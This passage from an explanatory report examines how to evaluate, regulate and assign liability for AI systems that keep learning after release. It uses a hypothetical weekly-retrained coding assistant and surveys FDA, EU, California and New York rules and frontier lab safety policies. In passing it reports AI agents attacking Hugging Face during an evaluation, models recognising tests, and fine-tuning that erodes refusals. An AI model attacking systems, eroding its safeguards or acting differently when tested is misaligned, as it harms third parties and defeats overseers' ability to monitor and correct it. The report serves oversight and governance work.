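The three-week study changed the users and held the AI fixed, while Jain and colleagues changed the AI's context and looked only at its answers. Neither study let users and the AI adapt to each other, so the evidence on mutual adaptation still comes mainly from theory and simulation.

### Following the users

The coding assistant's developer could study the complete loop with its own customers. It would randomly choose some consenting teams to stay on the version that passed the first evaluation, with learning switched off. These teams would provide a baseline for changes in users, as the frozen copy does for changes in the system. Other consenting teams would use the learning version, and the developer would measure both groups in the same way.

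The developer should assign whole teams, because colleagues share notes and copy each other's habits. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as those in the three-week study, each group would need about 390 people if they were all independent. But teammates tend to resemble each other. With ten people per team and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the number rises by a factor of $1+9\times0.05=1.45$, to about 570 people or 57 teams per group, which is feasible for a company with 1,000 teams.

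After six months, programmers from both groups do the same prepared job, half with the original assistant and half with the current one. The job includes several tempting security shortcuts, and outside reviewers who don't know which version anyone used count the insecure changes that get through. The results might look like this:

| Version used for six months | Insecure changes, tested with the original | Insecure changes, tested with the current version |
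|---|---|---|
| Original | 4% | 5% |
| Learning version | 7% | 10% |

Among people who used the learning version, the rate has risen from 4% to 10%. The change in the assistant alone accounts for one of those six points, the change in the users alone accounts for three, and the other two appear only when the changed users work with the changed assistant. If the developer tested the new version only on people who were used to the original, the test would show only a one-point increase. Rolling back the weights would bring the rate down only to 7%. The developer could then test the same people again after two months on the original version to find out whether their old habits return.

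The choice of measure matters as much as the random assignment. OpenAI tried its update on a small group of users before release, but it mostly measured whether they liked it. Acceptance and satisfaction are poor measures here because the assistant influences both. Better measures include how many planted faults programmers find and how well they work with the assistant switched off.

The developer also has to keep track of people who leave. If 70 of 100 users are satisfied and ten of the dissatisfied ones quit, satisfaction rises to 78% although nobody has changed their mind. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring that looks only at overall patterns, such as similar text turning up in unrelated tasks, and deliberately avoids tracking individuals. This protects privacy, but it can't distinguish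 people who have changed from new people who have taken their place. The developer could tell them apart in a smaller group of volunteers who agree to be tracked.

### Agreement as proof

A user whom the system has changed may confirm what it said about them, whether or not it was right. Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, gives the example of an AI that infers anxiety from a person's language and adjusts its questions and advice to match. Later, the person describes themselves more as the AI did. The AI may have detected anxiety that was already there, made the person more anxious, or only taught them to describe themselves as anxious.

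A harmful system can appear more accurate than a helpful one. If an AI correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from their friends and helps them avoid it, its prediction looks wrong. But the prediction looks right if the AI instead recommends fewer unfamiliar activities and the person becomes isolated.

Kim's remedy is to separate making a prediction from revealing it and from acting on it. The coding assistant could predict which of two software libraries each team will choose for a new project, then keep the prediction secret from one group of teams, recommend the predicted library to a second group, and recommend the rival library to a third. Suppose 60% of the first group choose the predicted library, compared with 85% of the second and 30% of the third. The prediction was right 60% of the time without any recommendation, only slightly better than a coin toss, and the recommendations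 changed what teams in the other groups chose. With only the second group, the developer might have reported an accuracy of 85%.

The person who judges the outcome must also be independent. This rules out a doctor who has already seen the AI's label, and a user who fills in a new questionnaire after weeks of discussing the label with the AI. Collecting people's own descriptions before they hear the AI's helps, as does later comparing these people with others who never heard it. Kim reports no trial of these methods, and some have ethical limits, since a developer can keep quiet about a software library but not about signs that somebody is suicidal.

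### What user studies can miss

A comparison between groups can't detect a change that affects both. Programmers who stay on the original version still read code that other people's assistants wrote and pick up the same habits from colleagues elsewhere. If the whole profession becomes less careful, the difference between the groups may stay at zero.

Harm to a few people also disappears in an average. If 2% of 570 programmers were vulnerable, that would be about 11 people. The developer would need a separate study of users who seem to be at risk, and to find them it would first have to know what makes users vulnerable.

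Even a clear difference doesn't show whether the change is bad. Programmers might question the assistant less because it has made them complacent, or because it has given them good reasons to trust it. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that recommenders shouldn't try to stop good arguments from changing people's minds. Testing how well users judge planted faults helps with code, but personal advice often has no right answer to compare their judgments with.

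All these methods are also useful for fixed models, since the three-week study found changes in people who used one. But results for a fixed model stay relevant longer. After a six-month trial, people may still be using the same fixed model, whereas the coding assistant will have had 26 new sets of weights. Its developer would need to keep the study going and start a new group every few months on a frozen copy of the latest version. This would also spare the first group from using an outdated assistant for years.

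## How regulators and developers authorise later changes

Until now, the coding assistant's developer has set its own rules for accepting updates. In some industries the law sets them. Usually a company tests a product, somebody approves that version, and any significant change needs a new approval. If every Sunday's training counted as a significant change, the developer would need 52 approvals a year. To avoid this, some legislators let a company get future changes approved in advance, and others require a new approval only once changes pass a threshold.

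### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed rules of the first kind. A medical device maker must normally apply to the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application.

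According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** each planned change and the reason for it, how often it will happen, whether software or a person will make it, and whether every copy of the device will get the same change.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, release the update and tell users.
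- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and what the company will do about the risks.

The company still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but it keeps this evidence in its own records. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the current version describes the same three parts.

The guidance's example scenarios include software for skin lesions. Going by the kinds of change the FDA considers suitable, a plan for such software could cover retraining on new pictures from the same patient population, or accepting pictures from another make of camera. It could also cover a specific claim about one group of patients, once the company had enough data on them. It could not cover a new intended use, so the company would have to apply again if it wanted the software to diagnose something else.

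A plan can include changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency will consider such plans, but it describes the area as still evolving and suggests that companies limit what automatic updates may do. The guidance doesn't include the number of authorised devices that learn in use. The FDA's caution suggests that there are few. Counting devices with plans wouldn't show how many there are, because a company can also use a plan to replace one fixed model with another once a year.

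The FDA doesn't regulate coding assistants, but suppose its rules applied to this one. The plan could describe the Sunday training, name the data and the recipe, and require every candidate's refusal rate on harmful requests to be within one percentage point of the original's. Without asking the FDA's permission, the developer could then release each update that passed, but it would have to record the update and tell users about it. Releasing a candidate that had failed would deviate from the plan, and a medical device changed in this way would generally be illegal to sell.

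The assistant's notes file would be much harder to authorise, because the assistant may write almost anything in it. The FDA allows local changes, which differ between hospitals or patients, but it recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test.

In effect, the agency approves the update rule once and doesn't review each resulting update. A change to the plan generally needs a new application. A system that keeps learning by a fixed procedure can therefore fit within a plan, but a self-modifying system would fall outside the plan the first time it changed that procedure.

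The law also limits which version of an earlier device a company may use for comparison. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a plan, the company must compare its new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This prevents small losses in performance from lowering the standard, but only until the FDA clears a device that includes the changes. That device can then serve as the next comparison.

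### When a change makes a new system

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Recital 128, changing the operating system or software architecture, for example, may affect compliance.

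The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to such a system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

"Determined in advance" could mean that the provider must foresee each change in behaviour, or only that it must describe the training procedure and set limits on the results. The second reading seems more plausible, and a tested weekly update should qualify under it. The first would leave the exception with hardly anything to apply to, because nobody can list what the coding assistant will learn next March. But the recital also requires the provider to have *assessed* the changes at the start. Testing only the version at release doesn't meet that requirement, because the system hasn't changed yet. The provider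 would need something like the twelve-week trial with twenty copies.

Article 15(4) also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The coding assistant's training on accepted code is a loop of this general kind, though it is less clear whether insecure code counts as a "biased" output. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, including fixed models, to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime.

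Helping programmers write code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these rules would not apply to the weekly update. They would apply if the developer also sold the assistant as a way to evaluate the programmers' performance, because evaluating workers is on the list. The Sunday training would then need a new assessment unless the first one had covered it. For most uses on the list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so this is a weaker check than an application to the FDA.

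None of this has been tested in practice. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

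### Thresholds that learning can stay below

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and the provider must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies another provider's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

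A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is

$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Suppose that the coding assistant's developer started with another company's model, which has 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about $6.3\times10^{24}$ calculations, a third of which is $2.1\times10^{24}$. If each Sunday's training covers 200 million tokens, it takes about $8.4\times10^{19}$ calculations. Even if regulators added up all the updates, the developer would reach the threshold after 25,000 Sundays, or about 480 years. In the RefusalGuard experiment, ten harmful examples were enough to weaken a model's internal signals of refusal.

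The notes involve no training, so they would never count. The presumption of systemic risk may also leave out learning after release, because Recital 111 describes the total as the computation used to improve a model before deployment.

The column in Mint argues that small models that train continually on specialised work could become far more capable than their size suggests, while staying well below any threshold that would bring them to a regulator's attention.

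Compute thresholds are useful because a developer can estimate training compute before it trains a model, and the figure is a fairly good guide to which companies deserve attention. But the thresholds are a poor way to detect that a model has changed since somebody last tested it.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ calculations, including those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The developer of a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law sets no numerical test for substantial modification, but companies with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models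 that fall under the California law or the EU's systemic-risk rules, including some that the company uses only internally.

New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow the California law closely, so modified models should get much the same treatment there. However, developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California.

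At $6.3\times10^{24}$ calculations, the coding assistant's model is far below both states' thresholds, so its developer would not have to do anything. If the model were above the thresholds, the developer would have to publish a notice after a substantial modification but would never need approval. One Sunday's training would probably not count as substantial. Fifty-two Sundays' training might, but the duty would not arise on any particular Sunday unless the developer compared each version with the last one it had reported on.

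OpenAI has since suggested a different measure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would rest on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

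$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower values. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

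Like a compute threshold, perplexity misses what a system learns through text. If the coding assistant wrote itself an excellent guide to breaking into networks, the perplexity of its weights would stay the same. The proposal does better on monitoring. OpenAI wants the criteria at the first threshold to concentrate on how well people can monitor a model, which further training can change.

### What makes developers test again

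Companies' safety policies can go further than the law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. For a learning system, the important detail is which event triggers the next evaluation.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which the company has since rewritten, required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The coding assistant's weekly training would trigger an assessment twice a year under the second condition, but would take centuries to meet the first.

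When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, it recognised that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It responded with automated evaluations that can keep pace with these changes, alongside slower studies by experts. By August 2026 the company was rewriting its safety rules again, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

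OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review each time a model moves to a new stage of access. A model starts in sandboxed research, moves to use by OpenAI's employees, and may then go to customers. This works well for a model that changes only between stages, but the coding assistant keeps learning while customers are using it, and those changes never trigger a review.

The assistant's developer could put each Sunday's weights through the stages again, with a few hours of automated tests in a sandbox and a day of use by its own engineers before customers got them. It couldn't do this with notes that take effect within seconds, so for those it would need a trigger based on how the assistant behaves.

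The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests such a trigger, which would automatically require re-evaluation when a system drifts too far from its evaluated state. It also wants evaluators to state how long their results remain valid, and suggests continuous certification, in which regulators could monitor a model's behaviour as it changes. According to the post, none of these ideas is fully developed. For the coding assistant, a workable rule might require a full evaluation every quarter, after any change to the update rule, and whenever a weekly test shows the refusal rate half a point below the original's. A fixed model would need only the weekly test, mainly because its users or the surrounding software might have changed.

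### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. A passed test is one piece of evidence in a safety case, which must also include the reasons the test is relevant and the other conditions that must hold for the system to be safe.

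In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making this kind of argument earlier, at the training stage. It had reason to, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had decided to release the model. In August it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star".

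The documentation covers how the team trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, somebody from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new finding, such as a security hole, undermines the argument.

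The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, and transcripts of agents' work should be stored where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

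That limit is awkward for a system that learns in use. Cursor trains Composer by reinforcement learning on customers' reactions, so training and deployment are the same activity. The coding assistant isn't a frontier model. If the guidelines did apply to it, and its Sunday training used reinforcement learning, that training would need a safety case but the notes would not.

The developer could write one standing safety case for the weekly procedure, since writing a new one every week would probably become a formality. The argument might be that no update will make the assistant noticeably less safe, because every candidate must pass the refusal test, the monitor catches 90% of known harmful actions, and engineers can restore last week's version within an hour. The developer would then check these premises against each Sunday's results. If the monitor's catch rate fell to 75%, the argument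 would fail even if that week's update had passed the refusal test, and the learning would stop until somebody had repaired the argument.

OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This seems right, because a team can complete a list of safeguards without showing that they are enough. He would also give the board and technical staff veto powers, and would count attempted misconduct as an incident even if it was blocked.

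OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases. That month it also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first work is meant to complement those cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine, for example, the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give the assessors less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI is still approving its own changes until people outside the company can reject a safety case.

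### Who answers for what a system learns

Approval rules don't settle who is liable when a system learns something harmful. The column in Mint argues for dividing liability as in electricity supply, where the power company is responsible up to the meter and the household is responsible for its own wiring. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further learning. Once they had, the companies using the system would be strictly liable for any harm, however careful they had been.

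This makes sense for the column's main example, a law firm that trains its own copy of a model on the firm's opinions and transactions. The firm chooses the material and sees the results, while the developer may not be allowed to look at either. But the experiments on harmless tasks and further training suggest that developers don't yet know how to make safeguards that reliably survive learning, so few could meet the condition for protection.

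The meter is also hard to find in the coding assistant. In the login-check example, strict liability would fall on the customer that found the open page, even though that customer had never seen the other team's note and could not have prevented the training. The developer chose the training data, ran the training and approved the result.

EU law puts more of the burden on manufacturers. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates within its control, such as the Sunday training. However, the directive compensates only private individuals, and mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it might not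 cover a leak of customer records.

The law firm Katten points out in *When AI Runs Itself* (2026) that a securities firm usually can't escape liability by blaming its trading algorithm, and must name the people who supervise it. Katten suggests that a firm deploying a highly autonomous system should likewise name a senior person with the authority to pause it, and that firms could require documented human approval before a model modifies itself. A person could sign once every Sunday but not for each of 20,000 notes a week, so for the notes the named person would have to approve the limits on what the assistant may write and answer for whether those limits were adequate.

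A court would also need to know where the harmful behaviour came from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that it may come from the original training, later learning or both, while liability rules are based on the assumption that someone made an identifiable decision. For the coding assistant, someone decided to accept each set of weights, and testing saved copies with and without the notes can separate the causes. If the harm occurs only with both the new weights and a customer's own notes, responsibility may be shared.

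All this depends on snapshots and update logs, which the developer holds and might prefer not to keep. Courts could give developers a reason to keep these records by presuming, when they are missing, that the developer's training caused the harm. That would be unfair to a developer whose customer had insisted on having its own data deleted, so the contract would have to state in advance who bears the risk of missing records.
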